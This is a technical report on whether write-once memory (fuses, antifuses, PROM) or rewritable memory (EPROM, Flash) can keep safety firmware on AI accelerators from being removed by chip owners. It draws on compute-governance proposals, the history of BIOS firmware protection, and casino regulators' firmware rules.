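# Write-once and reprogrammable memory for locking safety firmware in AI accelerators

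## Safety firmware and what it means to lock it

AI accelerators are the chips, mostly data-centre GPUs, that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Each one depends on firmware, the low-level code that starts a device and controls it. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that firmware also enforce rules about how people use the chip. For example, a chip with no valid licence would stop working. Firmware that enforces such rules is safety firmware. The rules are code stored in memory, so anyone who can rewrite that memory can delete them. The question for this report is whether the choice of memory can prevent that.

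The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sold abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which the mechanism may be "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled", or physical, such as an on-site audit. A rule in firmware would therefore satisfy the law, just as a rule in circuitry would. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who has designed chips, earlier described to Reuters a plan that would also keep unlicensed chips from booting.

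In early December 2026, it was unclear whether any of this would become law. Senators were considering the act as one of three chip-security bills for the annual defence package, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip measures for the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The industry's trade association had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. That dispute is about whether Nvidia can build the mechanism. How hard it would be for an owner to remove it is a separate question, which depends largely on the kind of memory used.

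### Accelerators, firmware and memory

High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A frontier developer may use more than 100,000 of them to train a model. Their small share of production and heavy use in frontier training explain the interest in putting rules on the chips. Such rules would leave nearly all other computing unaffected, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy data or an algorithm.

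An accelerator runs several pieces of firmware, and some are much easier to replace than others. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, describes the order in which they start. The boot ROM runs first, and no update can change it because it is fixed in the silicon at the factory. It checks the firmware of a small security processor, which then helps to start another processor, the GSP. Nvidia typically ships the GSP's firmware with its driver releases, so an administrator who installs a new driver usually replaces that firmware too.

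Firmware has to survive a loss of power, so it is stored in non-volatile memory. Some of this memory is read-only and never changes. According to Stanford lecture notes, the original Macintosh kept 64 kilobytes of instructions for drawing windows and text in read-only chips, on the assumption that every program would always need them. Write-once memory, also called one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, is memory that someone can write to after manufacture, but each bit can change in only one direction. The classic form is programmable read-only memory (PROM). Modern chips include small write-once elements, either eFuses, which are tiny links that a current permanently alters, or antifuses, which start as insulators and permanently become conductive. Flash is also non-volatile, but a device can erase it electrically and rewrite it in place.

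### What safety firmware would do

Safety firmware has four main proposed jobs. It could meter use by counting a chip's operations and signing the total so that a regulator can trust the figure. It could help to report location. A server in a known place sends the chip a "ping", and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. It could cap the number of chips that exchange data at high speed, which would keep an owner from assembling a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. And it could enforce a licence, a signed digital permit for a set amount of computation, by slowing or stopping the chip once that amount is used up, until the owner obtains another licence. O'Gara and colleagues discuss all four. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out the last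 three for policymakers.

Doing this in firmware is fast, but the protection is weak. An earlier report from the same think tank, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), suggested that firmware updates could put an early form of licence on exported chips in the short term, before anyone redesigns the silicon. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rates licensing as easy to roll out on existing chips, but rates its tamper resistance as "Low, when implemented using firmware". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about metering. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, already counts its floating-point operations and memory accesses, but Nvidia intended those counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them. Of the metering designs the paper compares, the one that reuses these counters is the cheapest and the weakest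 against an adversary.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a protective enclosure. That processor's firmware could then store the rules, which is probably safer, but they would still be code in a memory, so the same worry applies.

### Three questions to ask of any lock

To "lock" firmware can mean that nobody may change it, or that only the holder of a particular key may. Confusing the two meanings leads to mistaken arguments about memory. For any lock, it helps to ask what its designer has fixed, against whom, and at what scale.

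The designer might make the code itself unchangeable, as with a boot ROM. Any rules and mistakes in that code then last as long as the chip, so some governance proposals would require firmware updates instead. The security module in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* would block a chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date, so users would have to install the repaired version after someone found a flaw.

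A designer can instead fix only the key that the chip uses to check approvals of code or licences. In public-key cryptography, the approver signs with a secret private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key stored on it. O'Gara and colleagues want that public key in unmodifiable memory, because an owner who could replace it with their own could sign their own licences. The memory only has to prevent changes, since the key is public and reading it does not help an attacker. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stricter design that wires the key into the circuit at the factory. It avoids antifuses because writing the key after manufacture gives someone the chance to write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose.

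The designer might instead lock a counter so that it can go up but never down. One use is rollback protection, which makes a chip refuse firmware older than the version it last accepted. Without it, an owner could reinstall an old release that has a valid signature but lacks the new rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this protection critical wherever firmware-based rules change over time. Write-once bits suit such a counter because a chip can burn one fuse per step and cannot unburn it, but O'Gara and colleagues think the method is practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence. For a running total of arithmetic operations, they suggest Flash, which is rewritable, with regular backups and a capacitor to save the last value when the power fails.

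The attacker needs to be specified just as precisely. A remote attacker can only send the chip data and commands, while an owner can also tamper with it physically. Most chip security was developed to protect the owner from outsiders, but safety firmware has to be protected from the owner because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, "the users themselves could be attackers". Both CNAS reports warn that commercial versions of these mechanisms do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. How well-resourced an attacker to plan for is a matter of judgement. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale with three levels: attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend a great deal and do not care about being discovered. Petrie designs mainly against a clandestine non-state project with a billion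 dollars, and more ambitiously against a state that works in the open.

The memory does not stop whoever holds the signing key, because the chip is designed to accept what they sign. The key holder could be a manufacturer that changes its mind or acts under a government's orders, or a thief. Petrie notes that someone who stole the keys that authorise licences could issue unlimited valid licences and bypass the off-switch completely. The proposed remedies lie mostly outside the chip, such as requiring several independent parties to sign together. NVIDIA, which has an obvious commercial interest in opposing kill switches, argues that they "create single points of failure". That is a fair description of a single key that opens every chip.

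Scale matters because unlocking one accelerator gains an attacker very little. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. By that standard, a laboratory attack that takes weeks of skilled work per chip may be tolerable, while a software exploit that anyone can download would be disastrous, even if both defeat the same check. The threshold is debatable, since the CNAS working paper describes a reported smuggling case of 2,400 chips, which is well below Petrie's threshold but still significant.

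An attacker can break some rules by compromising only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues observe that where a rule limits cluster size, a few compromised devices could act as a bridge between clusters that are supposed to be separate, so the attacker would not need to compromise the rest. Location reports have a similar weakness. If an owner can copy the private key that a chip uses to sign its replies, another device can answer the pings from an approved address while the chip is somewhere else.

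### Four words for tampering

Writers on chip security use a family of terms that sound alike and promise very different things. O'Gara and colleagues define them as follows:

- *Tamper-proof* measures make tampering impossible for every relevant attacker, given what those attackers can do and spend.
- *Tamper-resistant* measures push the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, but not all of them.
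- *Tamper-evident* measures do not prevent tampering. They let an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that it has happened.
- *Tamper-responsive* measures act when the device detects tampering, for example by deleting keys if someone opens the enclosure. (The formal definition says "tamper-respondent"; the same report uses both words.)

The first two definitions depend on the attacker's budget, so the same chip can be tamper-proof in a friendly data centre and only tamper-resistant in the hands of a hostile state. People use "tamper-proof" loosely. O'Gara and colleagues describe a memory that wipes itself when it senses an intrusion under the heading "tamper-respondent", then call it "tamper-proof" in the next sentence, though they also say that the terms need more rigorous definitions. Tamper-evidence is useful only if someone inspects the hardware. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* says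 it may be sufficient where occasional inspections are possible, which rules out chips that smugglers have already hidden.

"Write-once" describes what the normal electrical process of writing can do to a bit, while the tamper terms describe what a person with tools and money can do to a chip. Someone with a focused ion beam, an instrument that adds or removes material on a finished chip, could still alter a memory that is strictly write-once. O'Gara and colleagues note that this instrument is getting cheaper.

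### A claim about PROM and Flash

According to one argument, PROM once made firmware unchangeable, and Flash removed that guarantee. If this is right, the way to secure a rule on an AI chip is to go back to memory that nobody can rewrite.

The general history of computing lends some support to describing firmware as "unchangeable". Until the mid-1990s, updating a device's firmware usually meant replacing the part that held it, most often a read-only chip in a socket, according to course material from Lumen Learning. This gave very strong protection against remote attackers, who could not replace the chip over a network. But the socket was there so that someone could replace the chip by hand, so the arrangement may have offered almost no protection against the device's owner, the person whom safety firmware most needs to stop.

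The claim is also about code, but a designer can fix other things too. An accelerator may keep its firmware in Flash and the key used to verify it in write-once memory. Anyone could then try to write new code into the Flash, but a chip that checks signatures properly would run only code approved by the holder of the signing key. Much of the guarantee would therefore survive the use of Flash, but it would depend on the key holder instead of the memory.

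## How write-once and rewritable memory hold a bit

Without power, a memory can keep a bit only as a lasting physical difference that a circuit can sense. In mask ROM, fuses and antifuses, the difference is whether a physical connection exists in the chip. In EPROM, EEPROM and Flash, it is a small trapped electric charge. Those three memories are erasable because the charge can be removed, whereas no ordinary electrical signal can repair a broken connection.

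### Bits built into the material

The manufacturer fixes the contents of a mask ROM during fabrication. Boot ROMs are normally mask ROMs. A photomask, the stencil that patterns one layer of the chip, determines where transistors or metal connections appear, and the presence or absence of one at a given position encodes a 1 or a 0. Applying a voltage later cannot add a missing transistor. Changing one bit takes a new mask and a new batch of chips, so even the manufacturer cannot correct chips it has already sold.

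PROM let customers write the data themselves instead of having the factory do it. In *Looking inside a 1970s PROM chip that stores data in microscopic fuses*, Shirriff (2019) opened an early example, the MMI 5300, which holds 1,024 bits. Each bit is a tiny nichrome fuse. The chip left the factory with every fuse intact, so every bit read as 1. To write a 0, the customer's programming machine raised one pin to 27 volts, far above the usual 5, and then applied 20 volts for a few microseconds to melt the chosen fuse. Shirriff found a crack about 700 nanometres wide in a blown fuse, which he had expected to have vaporised.

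The crack makes the bit permanent, but a commenter on Shirriff's article recalls that nichrome fuses had a reputation for "growing back" and that later materials left a cleaner gap. The manufacturer, MMI, also could not test a fuse without blowing it, so it added a spare row and column of fuses to test. Its datasheet still listed a programming yield of only a little over 95%.

Modern processors use a descendant of this fuse, the eFuse. It is often a narrow strip of polysilicon, which is silicon made of many small crystals, coated with silicide, a metal compound that conducts well. A few volts drive a strong current through the strip, which pushes the silicide along until a gap opens in the coating. The strip's resistance then rises sharply, and a sensing circuit reads the bit as changed.

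An antifuse, unlike an eFuse, starts out non-conducting because a layer of oxide about 2 nanometres thick separates its two conductors. Applying about 6 volts across the oxide breaks it down, and the resulting current melts a conducting path through it. As with the eFuse, a finished product can often supply the programming voltage itself, so its firmware may be able to write new bits years after the product leaves the factory.

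### Bits held as trapped charge

An EPROM (erasable PROM) stores each bit in a transistor with an extra conductor, the floating gate, surrounded by oxide. A high voltage gives electrons enough energy to cross the oxide onto the floating gate, where they stay for decades. Their charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the chip reads this change as a bit.

Ultraviolet light, but no electrical signal, can remove the electrons stored in an EPROM. Manufacturers therefore put a quartz window over the silicon. To change the contents, an engineer took the chip out of the product and left it under an ultraviolet lamp for about 20 minutes, which cleared every bit at once.

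The window was expensive, so manufacturers also sold the same silicon in an opaque package as a "one-time programmable" part. *Tamper-Evident, History-Independent, Subliminal-Free Data Structures on PROM Storage* (Molnar, Kohno and colleagues, 2006) suggests this part as a substitute for true PROM in voting machines, but calls it a relaxation of the write-once property because ultraviolet light could still reset the chip if someone removed the packaging.

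EEPROM (electrically erasable PROM) can be erased without a lamp. Part of its oxide is thin enough for electrons to cross by quantum tunneling, and the direction of the voltage determines whether they move onto the gate or off it. The first designs needed an extra supply of about 20 volts for erasing, but later ones generated the high voltage on the chip. The device's own software could then change the contents with a command, without physical access or special equipment.

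Flash uses the same trapped charge, but it shares the erasing circuits among many bits. This fits far more bits on a chip, but means that Flash erases whole blocks, typically of 512 bytes or more. Writing can only turn 1s into 0s, and getting a 1 back requires erasing the entire block. Between erasures, Flash is therefore one-way, like a memory made of fuses. But because Flash has an erase command, a designer who wants to keep it from changing has to control who can issue that command. Each erasure also wears the oxide a little, and a block lasts for roughly 10,000 to 100,000 erasures, a limit that matters for a usage meter that saves its total often.

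### Capacity and access

The memories differ in size by a factor of about a billion. Microchip's *Holding Registers* lists the eFuse contents of one security block, and the fields with a stated size add up to 926 bits. Microchip's *Fuse Bit Mapping* describes a block with 512 fuse bits for the customer and 32 more for start-up settings. Antifuse memories can be larger, and Raspberry Pi's *RP2350* (2024), the product brief for a small general-purpose processor, lists 8 kilobytes. Webinar slides from IN Semiconductor show a 32-kilobyte boot ROM on the same family of chips, with Flash outside the processor. Flash can be far larger still. Shirriff notes that a 128-gigabyte drive cost less than $20 in 2019.

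| Memory | Example of capacity | Erasable? | Who can write, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | 262,144 bits (RP2350 family boot ROM) | No | The chip manufacturer, during fabrication |
| Fuse PROM | 1,024 bits (MMI 5300) | No | A customer with a programming machine, usually before fitting the chip |
| eFuse | At least 926 bits (Microchip security block) | No | The manufacturer during testing, or the device itself later, unless a lock prevents it |
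| Antifuse | 65,536 bits (RP2350) | No | The manufacturer during testing, or the device itself later, unless a lock prevents it |
| EPROM | 4,194,304 bits (ST M27C4001) | Yes, the whole chip, with ultraviolet light | A customer with a programming machine, and again after each erasure |
| EEPROM | 16,384 bits (Intel 2816) | Yes, electrically, byte by byte | The device itself, at any time unless write-protected |
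| Flash | About a trillion bits (128-gigabyte drive) | Yes, electrically, block by block | The device itself, at any time unless write-protected |

### One-way does not mean frozen

In write-once memory, a bit is final once it has been changed, but bits that haven't been changed can still be written later.

In most current fuse memories, writing turns a 0 into a 1. (In the MMI 5300, it turned a 1 into a 0.) In such a memory, the word 0101 can still become 0111, 1101 or 1111, but never 0001, because that would mean restoring a fuse. A blank word, 0000, can become anything.

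How much this matters depends on what the bits represent. Take a 384-bit fingerprint of a public key, a fixed-length number that the chip computes from the key and compares with the stored value. About half its bits, 192 or so, will be 1s. To replace it with the fingerprint of a different key, an attacker needs a key whose fingerprint has 1s in all the same places, and a random key meets that condition about once in 2<sup>192</sup> tries. The attacker could therefore corrupt the fingerprint but could not feasibly make it match another key. A blank slot for a second key lacks this protection. If the chip will accept a key from that slot, anyone who can write to it can install their own.

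Single-bit settings can be worse still, because they can change in only one direction, and that direction may be the less secure one. Caliptra, published by the industry group CHIPS Alliance, is an open-source design for a root of trust, the small part of a device that all its other security checks rely on. The *Caliptra* specification includes a one-bit fuse that, when set, turns off the check for outdated firmware. A chip that leaves the factory with this bit at 0 has the protection, but one write would permanently remove it.

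Designers deal with this by adding lock bits. A lock bit is another fuse. Once it blows, the circuit that controls writing blocks further changes to a given region. Qualcomm's *QFPROM fuses* instructs manufacturers to blow such a bit once a region has its final contents, and describes separate locks for the key fingerprint and the secure-boot settings. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a variant in which the manufacturer locks a partition of the fuse memory by writing a digest, a checksum of its contents, into a reserved field. According to the *Programmer's Guide* for OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, software is expected to only read the partitions once the chip is in production.

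A lock bit cannot return to 0, so the region stays locked. But the fuses it protects can still physically blow. The control circuit blocks writes to them, so the protection is only as reliable as that circuit. The protection also starts only when someone sets the lock bit. Until then, anyone who handles the chip and has write access can blow the remaining fuses. This risk led Petrie to prefer a key wired in at the factory.

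### Counting with bits that cannot go back

The Caliptra guide lists the firmware version counters and the bits that cancel old keys as fields to write "In-Field", meaning after the chip is in use. Such a counter can burn one fuse per step. It can't count in ordinary binary, because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, and the burned fuse for the second digit can't return to 0. If Microchip's 255-bit rollback counter burns one bit per step, it allows 255 steps over the life of the chip.

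The same limit complicates error correction. Memories often store a few check bits with each word so that the chip can repair a misread bit. When the word changes, some check bits may need to go from 1 back to 0. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* warns against using such codes for counters and for key cancellation, because the checks will most likely fail after two bits have been burned. It recommends storing most of these bits in three copies and reading a 1 if any copy is 1, so that the bit still reads correctly if a fuse fails to blow. Raspberry Pi's chips also keep three copies of their page locks but use the majority value, according to documentation from the software project Embassy.

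A suitable code can even make write-once memory rewritable. In 1982 Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir published a scheme in which three write-once bits hold a two-bit value and can later hold a different one. The value 01 is first written as 100. To change it to 10, the device burns one more bit to get 101, which represents 10. This change would be impossible if the device stored the value directly, because the second bit would have to go from 1 back to 0. Whether a stored value can change therefore depends on the encoding as well as the memory.

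### Storing each bit with its complement

Molnar and colleagues used encoding for the opposite purpose, to expose any later change. They were concerned that a voting machine's software might alter ballots it had already recorded. A bit in their PROM can change only from 1 to 0. They store each data bit as a pair, writing 0 as 01 and 1 as 10, so 101 becomes 100110.

Every valid pair contains exactly one 1. To turn a stored 1 into a stored 0, an attacker would have to change 10 into 01, but the memory cannot change a 0 bit to a 1. The attacker can only clear the pair's 1, which leaves 00, an invalid pair. For example, clearing the first bit of 100110 gives 000110, and anyone who reads the memory can see that the first pair is invalid.

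The method doubles the storage, so a 384-bit fingerprint would take 768 bits. Molnar and colleagues also give a shorter version that needs *n* + ⌈log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + 1)⌉ bits for *n* bits of data, or 393 for the fingerprint. A code of that length can store the data alongside a count of its 0s. Clearing a data bit adds a 0 to the data, but clearing bits of the stored count can only lower the count, so an attacker can't make the two match again.

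A lock bit prevents changes as long as the control circuit works, while paired bits only make them detectable. To protect safety firmware, a chip could check the pairs at start-up and halt if any were invalid. An attacker with write access could then disable the chip but not relax its rules, which is the safer failure for most of the proposals in the previous section.

### Destroying a secret by finishing the job

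One-way writing also lets a chip destroy a secret stored in fuses, such as the value from which it derives its identity key. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, but the chip can blow the remaining fuses in that field, which then reads as all 1s whatever it held before.

Engineers call this zeroization, even where the result is all 1s. In *Tidying Up*, ZeroRISC, a company that builds on open-source security chips, describes adding zeroization to a fuse controller to meet FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. The standard requires the device to overwrite its secrets, erase any checksums of them, treat the old values as inaccessible and report whether the process finished.

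Blowing fuses takes a lot of charge, so the controller has to work through the memory word by word, and the power may fail halfway. A small fraction of fuses will also fail to blow because of manufacturing variations, and any fuse still at 0 after erasure reveals that its bit was a 0, though a 1 reveals nothing. ZeroRISC's controller therefore gives each partition a 64-bit marker and treats the partition as destroyed if enough of the marker's fuses have blown. The company suggests a threshold of more than 90%. The controller sets the marker before it starts erasing the secret, so a power cut cannot leave a half-erased secret that the processor still treats as usable.

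In Caliptra, locked fuses stay unchanged for the life of the device, except that the chip may zeroize (clear) certain partitions when its owner retires it. A chip can enter this final "Scrap" state from any other state without a password, which is sensible for an owner disposing of hardware. However, a lock that prevents a secret from being rewritten does not necessarily prevent it from being destroyed, so a licence scheme that relied on the secret would have to treat its absence as a reason to stop.

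### Why the firmware does not fit in the fuses

If fuses are so hard to reverse, the obvious idea is to put the whole of the safety firmware in them. The obstacle is size. A firmware image of one megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes of 8 bits each:

1,048,576 × 8 = 8,388,608 bits

A 384-bit key fingerprint is about 1/21,800 the size of the firmware image. The RP2350's entire antifuse memory could hold 1/128 of the image. Storing the whole image in chips like the MMI 5300 would take 8,192 of them, at an original price of $70 each.

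Even an elaborate security design uses little fuse memory. The fields in Caliptra's reference fuse map, which has room for sixteen key fingerprints from the manufacturer, add up to 3,432 bytes, or about a third of one percent of the image. Fuses take up a lot of room for what they store because each needs wiring and transistors that can carry the programming current, and the memory also needs control circuits. In the MMI 5300, the storage array covered only about a quarter of the silicon. Keeping three copies of a bit triples the space it needs.

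On-chip fuses therefore hold only the key fingerprints, counters and settings that give a chip control over everything else. Even a public key can be too big for fuses. ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has a 2,592-byte public key, 54 times the size of its fingerprint. The full key can be stored with the firmware in flash, and the chip checks it against the fused fingerprint. One fingerprint can also cover several keys. NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* describes a single fused fingerprint for up to 16 keys in Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots.

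The calculation rules out fuses for the firmware, but not other write-once memory. The opaque EPROM that Molnar and colleagues priced holds 4 megabits and cost $2.75, so two of them would have stored the one-megabyte image for $5.50. A manufacturer could also make a bigger mask ROM, which needs only about one transistor per bit. But nobody can repair a mask ROM, and a separate memory chip has a weakness unrelated to how it stores bits.

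### A chip on the board, or fuses in the processor

The weakness of a PROM, as with the old socketed firmware chips, is that someone can replace it. Molnar and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their design, but they warn that an attacker who swaps the storage unit for an identical-looking one with different contents defeats the whole scheme. The swap doesn't require changing any bits in the original PROM. A PROM on an accelerator's circuit board has the same weakness unless the processor can independently check what it reads. Soldering the chip down makes a swap slower, but a repair shop could still do it.

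Fuses inside the processor are on the same piece of silicon as its computing circuits, so an owner cannot replace the fuses without replacing the accelerator itself. For safety firmware, this probably matters more than the type of write-once cell.

The distinction between write-once and rewritable memory is hard to see in product documents. Qualcomm's "QFPROM" is a set of fuses inside a processor, although the name sounds like a separate chip. EPROM and EEPROM both have "read-only" in their names, but both are erasable. People still say that a PC's start-up code is "in ROM" when it is stored in Flash, and a "custom ROM" for an Android phone is a file that the user writes into Flash. When a manufacturer says that a rule is in ROM, a regulator has to ask whether the part has an erase command, who can issue it, and whether an owner could unsolder the part.

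## What the move from PROM to Flash changed

No program could alter the start-up code in early personal computers, but in later ones a virus could erase it. This code, the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), tests a PC's hardware and loads its operating system. IBM's manual for its first PC, released in 1981, called the BIOS "ROM resident". Programs on that machine could read the BIOS but not write to it.

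Firmware did not always mean fixed code. *The Liaison*, a short history of firmware (Smith, 2024), traces the word to a 1967 article by the computer scientist Ascher Opler. Opler used it for small control programs in a memory that was slow to write and fast to read, and he expected users to write some of these programs. The idea that firmware can't be changed probably comes from the read-only chips that later held it.

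### From the socket to the download

Owners of the earliest IBM PCs had to replace the BIOS chip before they could add a hard disk, and IBM sold the replacement. EPROM let manufacturers program a batch of chips with the latest version instead of ordering a new mask, but owners still needed someone to swap the chip.

EEPROM and then Flash let a computer rewrite its own BIOS. At first mostly technicians did this, but ordinary owners came to do it too as the chips improved and manufacturers began distributing new versions over the internet.

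PC makers adopted Flash during the 1990s because it made firmware cheap to repair. *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011), written for the US standards agency NIST, notes that manufacturers frequently update firmware to fix bugs, close security holes and support new hardware. With a socketed chip, each update meant mailing a replacement and visiting every machine to install it. The guidelines describe the BIOS as typically stored in EEPROM or other forms of Flash, and as "modifiable by end users".

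Rewritable firmware also let companies sell products before the code was ready. Smith recounts that in 2006 Nintendo's software for the Wii was running behind the hardware, so some early consoles came with a disc that installed the missing firmware. But a power cut during a firmware update could leave a PC unable to start, because the PC needed the half-written BIOS to begin a repair.

### Jumpers and boot blocks

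Some PCs with Flash kept part of the old protection by using a jumper, a small removable connector on the circuit board that had to be in the right position before anyone could write to the Flash. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *BIOS Protection* (2011) remembered the jumper as a "really good BIOS security mechanism" and asked whether updates were so frequent that the memory had to be writable all the time.

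The commenter was right about remote attackers, since no software can move a jumper. Another reader replied that someone might want to update hundreds or thousands of machines quickly. A jumper requires a visit to each machine, which Flash was supposed to avoid, and this is probably why jumpers became uncommon. Jumpers also offered no protection against the owner, who could move one in seconds.

Because Flash erases in blocks, a designer could lock only the boot block, which held the code that ran first, and leave the rest writable. This protected less of the memory but made updates easier. In Intel's 28F001BX, a Flash chip for PCs of the early 1990s, the 8-kilobyte boot block accepted changes only while the circuit board supplied about 12 volts to a particular pin. If an update to the other blocks failed, the code in the boot block survived and could load a fresh copy of the rest.

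Cooper and colleagues also describe using the boot block to verify the other firmware before it runs. A small part that rarely or never changes then checks a large part that changes often. Current accelerators divide the work the same way, with the fixed part inside the processor.

### The CIH virus and the official response

In 1998, a virus called CIH, or Chernobyl, became the first widely known software to destroy Flash firmware. It attacked Windows PCs and, according to Dark Reading's *Safer Boots* (2012), could corrupt the BIOS after erasing the computer's data. The BIOS attack worked only on PCs with one common chipset. A PC with a corrupted BIOS could not start, so its owner had to replace or reprogram the BIOS chip. If the BIOS had been in PROM, the virus could still have erased the disk, but the PC would have started.

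For many years attackers made little use of this opening. In 2011, 13 years after CIH was discovered, Route Fifty's *Your PC's trusty BIOS could make an attractive cyber target* quoted the NIST guidelines as calling it the only publicly known BIOS malware to have infected a significant number of computers. Cooper and colleagues expected the danger to grow because UEFI, the successor to the BIOS, follows a common specification. The BIOS had differed between manufacturers, so an attack on UEFI might work on many more machines.

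The CIH virus destroyed the firmware it overwrote. On an accelerator, the greater danger is a rewrite that keeps the chip running but removes the safety rule its firmware enforces. This takes more skill than corrupting the firmware, but both require write access to the memory.

Cooper and colleagues recommend that a PC install a BIOS update only if it carries a valid digital signature. Nothing outside this process should be able to modify the BIOS, and no component should provide a way to bypass the process. They also allow manufacturers to include a "secure local update", which a person authorises by being physically present at the machine.

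These measures protect the owner from malicious software. The guidelines explicitly exclude tampering "by physical replacement of the BIOS chip" and misuse of the local update. Safety firmware has to resist tampering by the owner, so a designer adapting the guidelines would have to leave out the local update. The recovery advice would also have to change, because Cooper and colleagues want administrators to be able to return to an earlier BIOS version when a new one fails, and rollback protection forbids this.

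Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* includes the keys that check updates, as well as the code, among the contents of the BIOS Flash. Keeping the keys there is reasonable if the attacker is a program that has to go through the update process, but not if the attacker is an owner with the equipment to rewrite the whole chip, including the keys.

NIST widened its advice in May 2018 with Special Publication 800-193, which it announced in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks* (2018). The new guidelines cover detecting unauthorised changes and recovering from them, as well as preventing them. Recovery would have helped the victims of CIH, whose machines had no way to restore themselves. According to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary by a firmware company, the protection requirements also cover security-critical firmware beyond the BIOS, including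 that of graphics processors. The guidelines remain influential, and OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for a root of trust, is organised around the same three aims.

### What casino regulators required

Casino regulators have long had a problem much like the one safety firmware poses. The state wants each slot machine to run exactly the program it approved, including the odds, but the machines sit on the premises of the casino operator, who is one of the people who might cheat. Many regulators draw on standards from Gaming Laboratories International, a private testing company. The Maine Gambling Control Unit, for example, adopted a later version of the company's casino standard for electronic bingo.

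By default, Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-11* (2000) required the program to be in a medium that the machine's own circuits and programming could not alter. Several technologies besides PROM could meet this requirement. A hard disk was acceptable if the manufacturer cut its write line, the connection that carries the write signal. A CD was acceptable if it was not rewritable and the manufacturer had closed it to further writing. Flash was acceptable if the manufacturer had physically disabled rewriting while the chip was on the board. Manufacturers who submitted an EPROM for testing had to put a label over its window so that light could not erase the program.

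The New Zealand Gazette's *Gaming Machine Software Standards*, published in May 2003, also treated a Flash chip with its write line disconnected as an EPROM "for all purposes". If the line stayed connected, the rules required controls on who could change the memory. A manufacturer could use a jumper, but it had to be inside the machine's locked logic area, and the software had to receive a signal showing how it was set. The machine had to record unauthorised access to the Flash in the same way as a door opening.

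As these rules show, PROM protected the program because the machine had no working way to write to it. Flash can offer the same protection if the manufacturer gives up the updates that were the main reason for choosing it.

### Nevada's two kinds of memory

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2016) defines a "conventional ROM device" as one "incapable of being altered while installed in a gaming device". It defines "alterable media" as storage devices whose contents can change during normal operation, except those that a manufacturer has made unalterable by an approved method. The Board's definition of ROM included both PROM and EPROM. An EPROM could therefore qualify as a conventional ROM device even though ultraviolet light would erase it, because nobody could erase it that way while the chip was in a working machine.

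The Nevada Gaming Control Board required machines with programs on conventional ROM to detect at least 99.99% of possible media failures, such as a damaged bit. An ordinary checksum can do this, but a person who alters a program deliberately can often adjust a few other bytes so that the checksum still matches. The Board presumably accepted this weaker check because it thought only accidents could change a program in this kind of memory.

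For any other memory, the machine had to verify that the program was an authentic copy of the approved one. It compared the program's digest, a fingerprint at least 128 bits long, with a stored value. If the method is sound, nobody can feasibly alter the program without changing its digest.

The manufacturer could store the value in plain form on a conventional ROM device. Anywhere else, it had to encrypt the value using a public/private key algorithm and a key of at least 512 bits. Encryption could therefore replace unalterable memory, but the minimum key length did not remain secure. Researchers broke a 512-bit key for RSA, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in 1999.

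Besides cryptography, the 2016 rules still required the code that started the check to be on a conventional ROM device, because an attacker who could rewrite the checking code could make it approve anything.

The Board also required manufacturers to set the unused parts of an EPROM or a fusible-link PROM to zero. Blank bits in these chips typically read as 1 and can still change, so filling the space with zeros stops anyone from adding code there later. Zeros would not prevent this in alterable media, so the machine had to test the unused areas for unexpected programs or data.

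In 2026 the Nevada Gaming Control Board dropped the separate treatment. Its *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2025), a draft dated 2 December, struck out the check for conventional ROM and the requirement to start the verification from it. The draft instead required every machine to authenticate its programs with a mechanism that is "protected from unauthorized alteration", without specifying the type of memory. For the servers behind networked games, it replaced "non-alterable media" with storage protected "through means acceptable to the Chair".

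The Nevada Gaming Control Board's new rules took effect on 13 March 2026 under its *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026). The Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) still define a conventional ROM device, but the rule on control programs no longer requires one.

| Requirement | Conventional ROM, 2016 | Other memory, 2016 | Any memory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
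| What the check must find | At least 99.99% of media failures | Any program that is not an authentic copy | Any program that is not an authentic copy |
| Minimum digest | None | 128 bits | 160 bits |
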